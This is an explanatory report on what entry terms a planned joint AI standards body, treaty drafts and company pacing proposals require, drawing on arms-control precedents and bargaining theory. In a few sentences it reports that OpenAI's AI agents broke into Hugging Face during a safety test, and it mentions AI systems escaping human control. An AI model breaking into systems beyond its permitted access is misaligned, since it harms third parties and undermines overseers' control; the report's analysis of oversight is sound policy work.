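# Joining a joint AI oversight body: whether developers must first freeze or retire capabilities

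## The question and the possible entry rules

In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three leading AI developers, were planning a joint body to set safety standards for their industry. OpenAI said publicly on 15 September that the work was under way, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of the detail comes from The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), which cites people familiar with the plan. They said the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives its tentative name, the Standards Authority, and lists its tasks. It would set standards for how developers test models before release, how they report safety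 incidents, and how outside auditors qualify. It was still undecided what the body could do if a member ignored those standards.

OpenAI would join this body after a recent accident. In July, during a safety test, a group of its AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. Suppose OpenAI or another founder tests its newest model and concludes that it could carry out serious attacks of that kind. The entry rules could require the company to stop training or delete the model before joining, let it join and delete the model a year later, or let it keep the model for as long as inspectors can watch what the company does with it. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the plan, reports that the planners had not settled who may join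 or on what terms.

People drafting weapons treaties have faced the same choice, and so have mediators deciding whether a rebel army must disarm before it enters government. Their answers differ widely.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The term has no agreed boundary, so people already dispute which developers the Standards Authority would cover. Developers train such a model by having computers process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers until the model's outputs improve. Engineers call the first stage pretraining. The final numbers are called weights. Anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file, and can run the model if they also have enough chips.

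Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Most proposals for international AI agreements set their limits in FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of such proposals, gives two reasons: more compute tends to bring more capability, and compute comes from physical chips, which have a concentrated supply chain and which outsiders can detect and count.

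An oversight body is an organisation or standing arrangement through which several developers or states jointly set, check or enforce limits on AI. The planned Standards Authority would be one. The term also covers looser arrangements, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact on internal controls and audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. An entry condition is something an actor must do before an oversight body admits it. Verification is how others can check that an actor is keeping its promise.

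Companies differ from states as members because a company answers to a government that can inspect it, fine it or seize its computers, so the law can back an agreement among companies. The planners of the Standards Authority modelled it on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. But while US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, no law yet requires AI developers to belong to the Standards Authority, so a developer that dislikes the entry terms can stay out.

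States have no authority of that sort above them. Finke (2026) reports in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that, according to the literature, violations of an AI agreement might lead to sanctions or a referral to the UN Security Council. In a more hopeful version, the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any one of them can halt development by withholding its key. A state can also bring its companies in with it, but a company cannot bind its state. The US-China dialogue on "superintelligence", through which the two governments mean to exchange testing methods and incident alerts, is purely between states, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Paris Call for AI safety and security has a mixed membership of six countries and ten AI companies, according to BetaKit's *Government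 of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

### Five entry rules

A developer freezes a capability by keeping it but no longer adding to it, and retires a capability by giving it up. An entry rule can require either step before admission. It can also require retirement at the time of admission, require it afterward, or never require it. These options give five rules worth comparing.

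| Rule | What it requires | When inspectors arrive | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retire first | Give up the capability, then join | After the capability has gone | South Africa, which dismantled its nuclear bombs before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 |
| Freeze first | Stop advancing, keep what one has, then join | After the freeze has begun | Northern Ireland in 1997, where Sinn Féin entered peace talks after an IRA ceasefire while the IRA kept its weapons |
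| Join then retire | Join with the capability and give it up by a deadline | On admission, before the deadline | The Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members declare their stocks and destroy them under inspection |
| Join and keep | Join with the capability and accept inspection or limits | On admission, and they stay | The five nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, which joined with their arsenals |
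| Step by step | Give up the capability in stages, each matched by a stage of admission | At the start, before the first stage | El Salvador in 1992, where the rebels disarmed in stages as the government carried out reforms and legalised their party |

Some of these comparisons are inexact. A ceasefire limits the use of weapons more than their growth, and the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty let inspectors into only the civilian sites they choose to offer.

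The Non-Proliferation Treaty appears twice in the table because it set different rules for different entrants. States that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their arsenals, while all others had to join without nuclear weapons. An AI body could easily come to do the same, letting founders keep their models but requiring latecomers to give theirs up. 李 reports that some people in the industry already fear the Standards Authority will become a barrier against competitors, especially developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download.

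### What freezing and retiring could mean for AI

The usual proposal for a freeze is a ban on training above a compute limit, and the level of the limit determines which developers it affects. The limits that Scholefield and colleagues compare across international proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, estimates that DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese developer, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is 4,000 times the lowest limit and less than half the highest. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a company can keep improving its models while obeying a fixed limit. To address this, one proposal would revise the limit once a year, while other researchers would revise it as often as every couple of months.

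A company could instead continue training but hold back release. This stops customers from misusing the model, but it doesn't prevent accidents during the developer's own work, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which happened in a test. The strictest freeze would therefore also cover internal use, since staff use existing models to build the next ones. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that in November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged Congress to adopt a partial version, which would bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train successors.

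Retiring a capability also comes in degrees. A developer that withdraws a model from service keeps the weights and can switch the model back on. Deleting the weights goes further, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a copy survives, and the developer still has the data, the code and the people that produced them. Breakout time therefore matters most, which is how long an actor that leaves or cheats needs to regain the capability it gave up. After deletion, it is roughly the length of a new training run, or close to zero if the developer kept a hidden copy. Surrendering chips lengthens breakout time most, because chips are physical and hard to replace, but the owner also loses every harmless use of them. Some capabilities can no longer be retired. DeepSeek, for example, published the weights of R1, so there are copies on machines that the company does not control.

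### The arguments for and against a precondition

Supporters of a precondition argue that it screens out actors that would not have complied anyway. If joining requires no sacrifice, an actor that means to cheat will join as gladly as an honest one and enjoy the reputation that comes with membership. Requiring developers to freeze or retire capabilities first discourages this, because an actor that intends to race loses much more by accepting limits early than one that intends to live under them anyway. Screening works only if developers actually give up the capabilities, so it fails if a company can delete its weights in public and keep a private copy.

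Members might also use talks as cover for a race, and the industry's pace makes this worry more pressing than it would be for most weapons. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The same report cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Six months of negotiation about seats and voting rules could outlast a developer's entire lead, so members could gain by stalling unless a freeze-first rule applied.

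A precondition also removes the danger before an inspection system exists. Even modest controls take months to set up. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. If a model is already dangerous, people remain exposed to it during those four months. Only retiring the capability prevents this, because a frozen capability still exists.

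Opponents reply that the most capable actors will stay out. Whoever is ahead has the most to give up and the least need of the others' permission, and a limit that doesn't cover the leader leaves out most of the danger. Finke considers it likely that an agreement would include every state able to house frontier AI development, and an entry requirement that keeps even one of them away defeats that aim. The Paris Call suggests how easily actors stay away. Its company signatories promised some independent testing, early warnings and the shutdown of systems that go wrong, which is far less than deleting a model, yet BetaKit lists the United States, China, Google and Meta among those that had not signed. The case doesn't show whether a stricter requirement would have kept out still more.

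The next objection is that once an honest developer retires its model, its rivals gain a relative advantage and may prefer to exploit it rather than keep the bargain. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. Amodei (2026) makes this argument about states in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His view deserves somewhat less weight because he runs a company that would lose by stopping, though he also put off Anthropic's next pretraining run by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else. The objection therefore seems much stronger against permanent retirement than against a short freeze.

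Honest companies face a second risk if the entry condition depends on their own danger ratings, because those that test hardest and publish most will have the most to give up. Outside testers cannot easily settle how dangerous a model is either. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluations as an immature science, and report that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A company told to delete a model because it passed such a test would have grounds to object. Some drafters would instead require developers to supply positive evidence of safety, which shifts the burden of proof but does not make the tests any stronger.

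The last objection is that nobody can check a retirement that took place before inspectors existed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats verification as important to whether international agreements are viable. Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, the coalition of members locates existing chips, tracks new ones and gives inspectors physical access, but this work starts only after states have joined. A developer that deletes its weights in March can show inspectors an empty disk in September, but a developer that cheated could show them the same thing. This is a strong objection to a retire-first rule for weights and a weaker one for chips, because inspectors can still count chips after their owner has handed them over.

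### What each kind of evidence can show

AI proposals and draft agreements show which entry rule their drafters chose, and sometimes why, but a draft that no state has signed cannot show how states would behave under it. Bargaining theory helps with the commitment problem because it identifies the conditions under which an early sacrifice draws others in or invites them to take advantage. The theory alone cannot establish whether those conditions hold for AI.

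Screening is easier to test. In a laboratory, researchers can change how much participants must give up to join while holding everything else constant, but the participants risk small sums of money, whereas a state risks its security. Treaty statistics cover real states, but governments tend to join treaties they would have obeyed anyway, so members may have a good record even if the entry condition had no effect.

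In arms control, some states disarmed before joining an inspection regime, and others joined first. Those cases involve states rather than developers, and a warhead can't be copied like a file. Peace settlements bear most directly on the fear of being left vulnerable, since a rebel group that gives up its guns depends on the other side keeping its word to survive. Technical work on verification can rule out some options. If no one can confirm that a capability has been deleted, a rule requiring deletion before entry would exclude only developers who admit they haven't deleted it.

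The only evidence about the companies and governments that would sit in an AI oversight body is their conduct in 2026. This evidence covers a few months, and much of it is announcements by parties with a stake in the outcome. A company that delays a training run by six weeks shows that it will accept a short freeze it chose itself, but the delay is very little evidence of how it would respond if the body asked it to delete a model.

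## What AI bodies, draft agreements and company proposals ask of members at entry

Even the treaty proposed by researchers who want to halt AI progress for decades would let a state join without first deleting a model or handing over chips. The state would have to stop training larger models once the treaty took effect, but it could keep using the models it already had. The plan that Anthropic's chief executive has proposed for the industry starts with less, since companies would let inspectors in first and agree on limits afterwards. The heaviest demand in any of these texts applies to states that leave.

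### A freeze that begins on joining

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States wrote the most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they want to prevent anyone from building it until developers know how to do so safely.

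Members must forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report its plans in advance and give the treaty's technical staff access to its code and data. The run can start only after both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in writing. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

These limits fit the draft's rule on chips, which lets a member leave a group of chips unmonitored only if it has no more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The researchers calculate that such a group would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cheat who stayed under the chip limit could break the training ban only very slowly.

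Members have 120 days to find every larger group of chips, bring it into a declared site, and submit a register of types, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers. They must then update the register at least every 90 days. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller groups may have to move their chips into a bigger centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. One alternative considered was a staged deadline, with ten days for the largest centres and longer for smaller ones. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but it would also give states more opportunity to hide chips.

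Under this scheme, a member keeps its chips but can lose the use of them. If the technical staff decide they cannot verify what some chips are doing, the owner must switch those chips off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. How much a state gives up by joining therefore depends partly on how good the inspection methods are at the time.

The rule for existing models is less strict. By the researchers' count, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Members could keep using all of them and train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP. The researchers chose this rule because many of these models' weights are public, so nobody can stop people from running them, whereas retraining them on a large scale takes enough chips for inspectors to notice.

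The researchers cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the START treaty of 1991 as precedents for a limit set below what members already have. The comparison is loose, because the first made navies scrap dozens of large warships and the second made the superpowers phase out thousands of warheads, while the draft would let an AI developer keep every model above the limit. Of the five entry rules, the draft comes closest to "join and keep", with a strict freeze from the start.

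The freeze also covers research. The researchers cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would in two years achieve what now takes about 9 × 10²⁴. They would therefore ban research that advances general AI and allow monitored training runs to use only techniques from an approved list. Members would have to give up much more than under a compute limit alone. This probably affects countries with few chips the most, since better algorithms are one of their main ways to catch up.

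### Models that are already dangerous

The researchers accept that letting members keep their models makes sense only if those models are safe to run. They argue that a halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, or could automate a large part of AI research, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how developers train new ones. That would require more invasive inspection than their draft provides for.

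They wrote this in 2025, and the condition looks less secure now. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. The Hugging Face break-in is a second reason for doubt, because about 95 percent of the roughly 1,200 agents involved ran an internal OpenAI research model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight's guide to the legal problems of slowing AI development. Amodei has a commercial interest in describing AI as powerful, and the break-in did little damage. Still, if such a model existed when the treaty took effect, its owner could keep running it, even though capabilities like that are why many people want a treaty.

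A treaty written today would need an extra clause for such models. The clause could subject their use to inspection, which would keep the join-and-keep rule but make it much more intrusive. Or it could set a deadline for deleting them, which would turn the draft into a join-then-retire rule for the most dangerous models only.

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, leaves a similar gap. It proposes a treaty for all United Nations members, with an international agency that would approve large training runs and the deployment of new models. Nobody could train a general model more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, unless they could guarantee its safety. A model counts as more powerful if it has more than 10¹² parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or if its developer expects it to be more capable than GPT-4.

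Developers have since trained many models that are better than GPT-4, and PauseAI does not say what should happen to them. Its proposal would let developers deploy only models without dangerous capabilities. If the agency applied that test to models already in service, some members would have to withdraw theirs soon after joining, but members could keep all their existing models if the test applied only to new ones.

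PauseAI, which exists to demand a pause, urges individual countries, above all the United States, to pause at once without waiting for a treaty. But it also says that nobody can expect a country to give up its competitive advantage for long while others carry on. It sets no terms of admission, so it treats an early national pause as desirable but not as a condition of membership.

### The staged path

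The superintelligence treaty paper acknowledges that governments don't yet have the will to sign such a treaty, so it adds a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures between states and works up to the full agreement. States would first give up some of their secrecy. The paper notes that arms control has usually developed this way.

Of the texts discussed here, this version comes closest to a step-by-step rule, but it lacks the reciprocity that helped make that rule attractive in El Salvador, where each side made concessions in response to the other's. The researchers make the later AI steps depend on growing political will. A state could therefore share information for years while continuing to train larger models, and its partners would have little leverage over it. Matching each restriction to a benefit would help. The full draft already contains a suitable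 benefit, since members can normally buy AI chips from each other while outsiders normally cannot.

### What a state gives up when it leaves

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires a state that withdraws to surrender or disable its chips over 12 months. As a member, the state could have run tens of thousands of those chips under inspection for years. The draft's heaviest disarmament requirement therefore applies when a state leaves, a case that none of the five entry rules describes.

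The researchers fear that a country might join, build up a chip industry with other members' help and then leave, and several other clauses address this danger. The executive council, which governs the treaty, could cap the number of AI chips that members make each year, so that none could stockpile them for use after withdrawing. Sales of chipmaking machines between members would also need the council's unanimous approval. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, but a factory can keep producing them for much longer.

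The alternative was to destroy the world's AI chips and the factories that make them. The researchers estimate that a country trying to break out would then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to stop it. They decided against this because it would also end harmless uses of AI, and because they wanted a treaty that states might sign. The exit clause is meant to recover some of the lost safety by requiring a state to give up its chips only if it stops accepting inspection.

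Whether it would work depends on what happens at entry. Because a member state has gathered its chips at declared sites, the other members know where they are and can disable them more easily if it withdraws. But a state that leaves to build a forbidden model would have a strong reason to keep its chips. The remaining members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on data centres. That threat might deter a small country, but it is much less believable against the United States or China. The council could not order joint action against either, because its decisions must be unanimous and those two are its first members. Each could still act alone against the other, at the risk of war.

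States will consider this clause before they sign, especially if they expect to change their minds, because they would lose chips on leaving. States that stay out would have trouble buying chips and would face the same sanctions and strikes if they pursued superintelligence. The researchers rely on this pressure, along with benefits for members, to bring in reluctant states.

### Inspectors first, limits later

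Amodei sets out three steps. First, each leading AI company gives a permanent team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says the steps need not come strictly in this order, and that pacing does not mean halting training. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Amodei reports in his follow-up essay that it had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

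A company would therefore admit evaluators before it had accepted any limit. Amodei puts evaluators first because he thinks someone inside each company will need to verify pacing commitments. This order addresses the main weakness of a freeze-first rule, which requires an applicant to stop before anyone can confirm that it has. The drawback is that nothing slows down during the first step. The evaluators would check, report and assess, but the company would still decide whether to stop a training run.

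For the second step, Holland & Knight describes one form the limits could take. Members would agree that once a model shows a certain ability, such as breaking into software on its own at a given rate of success, its developer must pass set safety tests before developing it further or releasing it. A company whose model was already past that point when it joined would have to stop immediately until it passed, while a company with a weaker model could join without pausing. The rule would therefore impose a freeze at entry only on the leading developers. This puts the burden on the companies with the most dangerous models, but it also gives them the least reason to join.

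American competition law is a further obstacle to any freeze that companies agree among themselves. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including agreements simply to restrict output, as illegal without weighing their benefits. Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat a pacing agreement this way, and that a safety motive would then be unlikely to save it. Courts would probably treat companies more favorably if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable. A rule that applicants must stop training before they join would closely resemble an agreement to restrict output, so the Standards Authority would take on legal risk by adopting one. This gives it an incentive to choose a join-and-keep rule even if its members would privately prefer something stricter.

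A government can avoid this problem by imposing the limit by law, which leaves companies no terms of entry to negotiate. Amodei prefers regulation for another reason. In his essay, quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he says it also reaches companies that are unwilling to cooperate. But legislation is slow, so he also wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. The terms of entry matter most before a law passes, because companies can still refuse them.

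According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Amodei's third step, coordination with China, would itself proceed through four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. This is again close to a step-by-step rule, with the freeze last. Starting with bioweapons is sensible because each side loses very little by agreeing, but for the same reason an early agreement would be weak evidence that either would later accept a pause.

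The two plans differ most in how they treat China. Under the superintelligence treaty, China would be a founder and could normally buy chips from other members. Amodei would keep restricting the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China while seeking its cooperation. He also wants stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). These measures fit his view that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but they leave the United States with less to offer China. The New Indian Express makes a related criticism, that in his essay he asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time.

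### Capability as the ticket of entry

Under the superintelligence treaty, the most advanced states get the best terms. The United States and China hold the first two seats on the executive council, and other states with significant power or influence over AI development may join them later. Each council member can veto decisions by the technical staff. Short-notice inspections of suspected secret sites also require the council's unanimous agreement, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory, while an ordinary member could not.

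This seems to reward racing. A government that expects a treaty in a few years has a reason to build data centres and chip factories now, to gain enough influence to claim a seat. An opinion piece in The American Conservative makes a similar complaint about companies, arguing that Amodei's proposals would create a cartel because established companies can bear the burdens of regulation and new ones cannot.

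The reply is that a body without the United States and China would control very little. The researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both estimates date from 2025 and are rough, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. A treaty needs the United States and China most, but it also needs a way to halt development in the countries behind them.

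That reply justifies admitting the leaders as they are more than it justifies their privileges. China's membership matters a great deal to other members, but its power to block a visit to a suspicious Chinese data centre makes the treaty less useful to them. The researchers might answer that great powers will join only on terms that suit their security and economic interests, in which case the veto is needed to get them to join. Their proposal also has the two countries use their own intelligence to check on each other, which reduces the damage a veto could do but gives smaller members no similar assurance.

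An oversight body could bring a capability under control without giving its owner a seat. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status makes ordinary membership difficult. Under one proposal, it would declare itself bound by the treaty's principles and accept inspections, much as it already does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors would then see the industry's most important factories, though Taiwan would have no vote.

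Drafters could also weaken the incentive to race by setting a qualifying date that has already passed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 with a 1967 cut-off, so no country could gain the right to keep nuclear weapons by rushing to build them. The superintelligence draft leaves council seats open to states that become powerful later. Its limits on training and chip production would slow their rise after the treaty takes effect, but not before.

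### When a freeze has no end date

A government that accepts a freeze will want to know when it ends. Finke examines this question for a compute limit signed by China and NATO members. He finds that none of the earlier treaties he reviewed, on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, sets criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly cover what happens when one state wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. AI negotiators therefore have little to copy, and some people see the lack of agreement on this point as a barrier to any deal.

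Leaving out terms for withdrawal would make joining riskier. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty without such terms unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. All the parties can still agree to end the treaty, but any one of them can keep the others in by refusing.

The superintelligence draft names some conditions for lifting the halt. One is that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, has a record of solving problems over several years. Another is an expert consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. Reasonable people could disagree for a long time about whether developers had met either condition. The United States and China could each veto a higher training limit, so either could keep the other frozen.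 A dissatisfied member could leave only by giving up its chips.

A cautious government would therefore treat this freeze as permanent when deciding whether to join. Suppose it expects AI to add a certain amount to its economy each year. With a two-year freeze, it would lose part of that gain for two years. With an open-ended freeze and the same training limit, it could lose the same amount every year for decades. This makes joining under an open-ended freeze a larger economic sacrifice, whether the freeze starts before admission or on the same day.

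Finke recommends a fixed period instead. Members would set up a new organisation at the start, and when the period ended it would specify the conditions under which AI development could safely proceed. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Nobody can dispute whether a date has passed, and governments know how long they will have to wait before the terms are reconsidered. But Finke points out that developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the last months preparing to expand. The freeze might therefore end in rapid expansion unless it also covered preparations.

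Finke considers leaving the decision to a council of experts, but sees difficulties there too. A government might worry most about unemployment while the council worried about AI systems escaping human control, and governments that foresaw such disagreements would be less willing to join. The members could instead give the council a narrower task, such as judging whether researchers had solved a list of technical problems agreed in advance. That would be easier to settle, but might miss a danger not on the list. Finke ranks accuracy about the real level of risk as the most important property of an ending condition, followed by respect for sovereignty.

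His terms for leaving are also much lighter than those of the superintelligence treaty. He suggests four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre took about that long. A member that saw an outsider start building a rival centre could give notice and be free of the limit by the time the outsider finished. The same clause would let any member give notice, keep all its chips and resume training four months later. Easy withdrawal makes a freeze easier to accept but less dependable afterwards. The superintelligence treaty is harder to leave, so joining it is a bigger commitment.

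### The proposals compared

None of these proposals requires developers to freeze or retire capabilities before joining. The table lists the steps for companies in Amodei's plan separately from the step for governments.

| Proposal | Before entry | On entry | Later, or on leaving | Nearest entry rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (states) | Nothing | Stop training above 10²⁴ FLOP; declare chips within 120 days | Keep existing models and monitored chips; on leaving, surrender or disable chips over 12 months | Join and keep, with a freeze |
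| The same treaty, staged version (states) | Nothing | Share information and build confidence | Accept further limits up to the full treaty | Step by step |
| PauseAI (states) | Nothing, though it urges countries to pause at once | Stop training beyond GPT-4 unless safety is guaranteed | Submit new models for approval; no terms for leaving | Join and keep, unless the agency also judges models already in service |
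| Finke (states) | Nothing | Accept a compute limit for a fixed period | Follow conditions set by a new organisation; four months' notice to leave | Join and keep, with a freeze |
| Amodei, steps one and two (companies) | Nothing | Admit embedded evaluators | Accept common standards and limits on pace | Join and keep |
| Amodei, step three (states) | Nothing | Start with narrow bans, such as one on AI-assisted bioweapons | Move up through stricter levels, possibly to a full pause | Step by step |

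## What bargaining theory says about the order of steps

These AI proposals all let members join before giving anything up. Bargaining theory helps explain why and shows when a sacrifice before entry would help. Most of the theory concerns states that bargain over territory and can go to war if talks fail. For AI, capabilities take the place of territory, and war corresponds to whatever an actor can do without an agreement, such as racing ahead or sabotaging a rival.

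### The commitment problem

War is destructive, so two states should be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fail to. One of his answers was the commitment problem. Nobody can force a state to keep its word once it would gain from breaking it. The other side foresees this and refuses a settlement that both would prefer to war.

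In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out when this happens. A weak state that expects to grow strong must promise its stronger neighbour a large share of future benefits to prevent an attack now. But once it is strong, it will accept no less than it could win by fighting, so it can credibly promise only the rest. If this leaves the neighbour with less than it could get by attacking today, the neighbour attacks.

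Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus. The shift in power is how much more the rising side could get by acting alone in the next period than it can now. The bargaining surplus is what remains to share after each side receives what it could get by acting alone.

In Powell's territorial example, fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the territory's value. If the states care almost as much about the future as about the present, the declining state attacks when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war would destroy a fifth of the value, that threshold is 25 percentage points. The states can still reach a deal if the rise is smaller, or if a rise above the threshold is spread over many periods, because they can then adjust the terms as they go.

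If two developers freeze at the same time, neither gains on the other, so the freeze prevents the shift in power that would make their promises worthless. A fast-rising developer could even offer the freeze as its concession. But a developer that freezes or retires capabilities alone shifts power to its rival, which then has less reason to honour whatever it promised in return. The theory therefore supports a common freeze date much more strongly than a rule that each applicant must retire its models before admission.

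Negotiating can also shift power. Powell points out that when a state negotiates instead of attacking, it gives any advantage of striking first to the other side. If that advantage is large enough, talks fail even though neither army has grown. Similarly, a developer that pauses training to negotiate gives its rivals time.

### Bargaining over the source of future power

Territory yields soldiers and revenue, so a state that gives up land now has less bargaining power later. Fearon (1996) modeled this problem in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. In each round, one state proposes a division of the territory, and the other accepts it or fights. The land each state holds after one round determines its chance of winning a war in the next. A developer that gives up its best AI model is in a similar position if it could have used that model to build a better one,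 because the loss weakens it in every later round.

Fearon found that even on these terms, the states never fight if they can divide the land as finely as they like and a small loss of land causes only a small loss of strength. The state making the proposals takes a slice small enough that its rival would rather give it up than fight, and then takes another. In the simplest version, where a state's chance of victory equals its share of the land, this continues until the rival has nothing left.

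Each slice is very small, however. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the conceding state would lose as much from a war as it gains from holding all the land for one round, and that it values each round at 90 percent of the one before. If land had no effect on military strength, the state would concede 10 percent of the land at once. When land does affect strength, the state concedes only 1 percent per round and takes ten rounds to give up as much. Actors are reluctant to give up the sources of their power and do so in small pieces. This is a problem for a retire-first rule, which requires them to give up everything in one round.

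How far the concessions go depends on how much a little extra land improves a state's chance of victory. If the effect is weak, the two sides end up with roughly equal shares from almost any starting point. If it is strong, the side that starts ahead gradually takes most or all of the other's land. For AI, the equivalent question is whether a small lead compounds. Amodei reports that models increasingly help to build their successors, which suggests that it might, although he also says that rivals have so far stayed within months of each other. The more a lead compounds, the more reason a developer has to refuse an early concession.

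War becomes possible again when the loss comes all at once. Fearon's example is land beyond a river or mountain range that gives whoever holds it a sudden military advantage. In his model, even a small jump in power could cause war if the states were patient enough. Powell traced this result to an assumption that patient states lose almost nothing by fighting. If war instead destroys a fixed fraction of the value, only a jump of at least *d*/(1 − *d*) is sure to cause a breakdown, the same threshold as before. Small jumps are therefore less dangerous than Fearon's result suggested, but deleting a developer's most capable model could still cause a large jump.

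### Cutting the bargain into steps

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling suggested dividing a bargain into steps small enough that neither side risks much on the other's next move. Tingley recounts in *The Dark Side of the Future* that later theorists gave similar advice. They reasoned that people cooperate more when they expect to deal with each other again, and that spreading a bargain over time gives them more future dealings to lose. Their examples included opposing units in the trenches of the First World War that showed restraint after facing each other for months.

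Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a dangerous model. The payoffs below are invented. If both retire their models, each gains 6 from a safer world and 4 from staying in an oversight body that offers benefits such as shared testing. If only one retires its model, it loses 8, while the other gains 12 but is expelled from the body. If neither does, both get 0.

Suppose A has to go first. It gets 10 if B follows and loses 8 if B does not, so A gains on average from going first only if the chance that B follows is greater than 8/18, or about 44 percent. But once A has retired its model, B gets 12 by cheating and only 10 by following. A foresees this and keeps its model, so each ends up with 0 when each could have had 10.

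Suppose instead that the sides retire the capability in four equal steps, with membership continuing after the last. Each completed step is worth 1.5 to each side. A side that cheats at any step gains 3 but loses all later benefits.

| Exchange | Gain from cheating | What the cheat forfeits |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 12 | 10 |
| Step 1 of 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Step 2 of 4 | 3 | 8.5 |
| Step 3 of 4 | 3 | 7 |
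| Step 4 of 4 | 3 | 5.5 |

Cheating is no longer advantageous at any step. Going first is also less risky, because A can lose only 2 on the first step. A therefore needs only about a 17 percent chance that B will follow to make going first worthwhile, provided both sides complete the later steps.

The value of membership matters as much as the number of steps. Without it, a developer that cheated at the last step would still gain 3 but forfeit only 1.5, so both developers would expect that step to fail. With nothing left to protect after the third step, that step would fail too, and so would each earlier one. Adding more steps would not help, because a developer that cheated at the last one would always gain twice what it gave up. A body that wants members to finish retiring a capability must therefore still have something to offer them afterwards.

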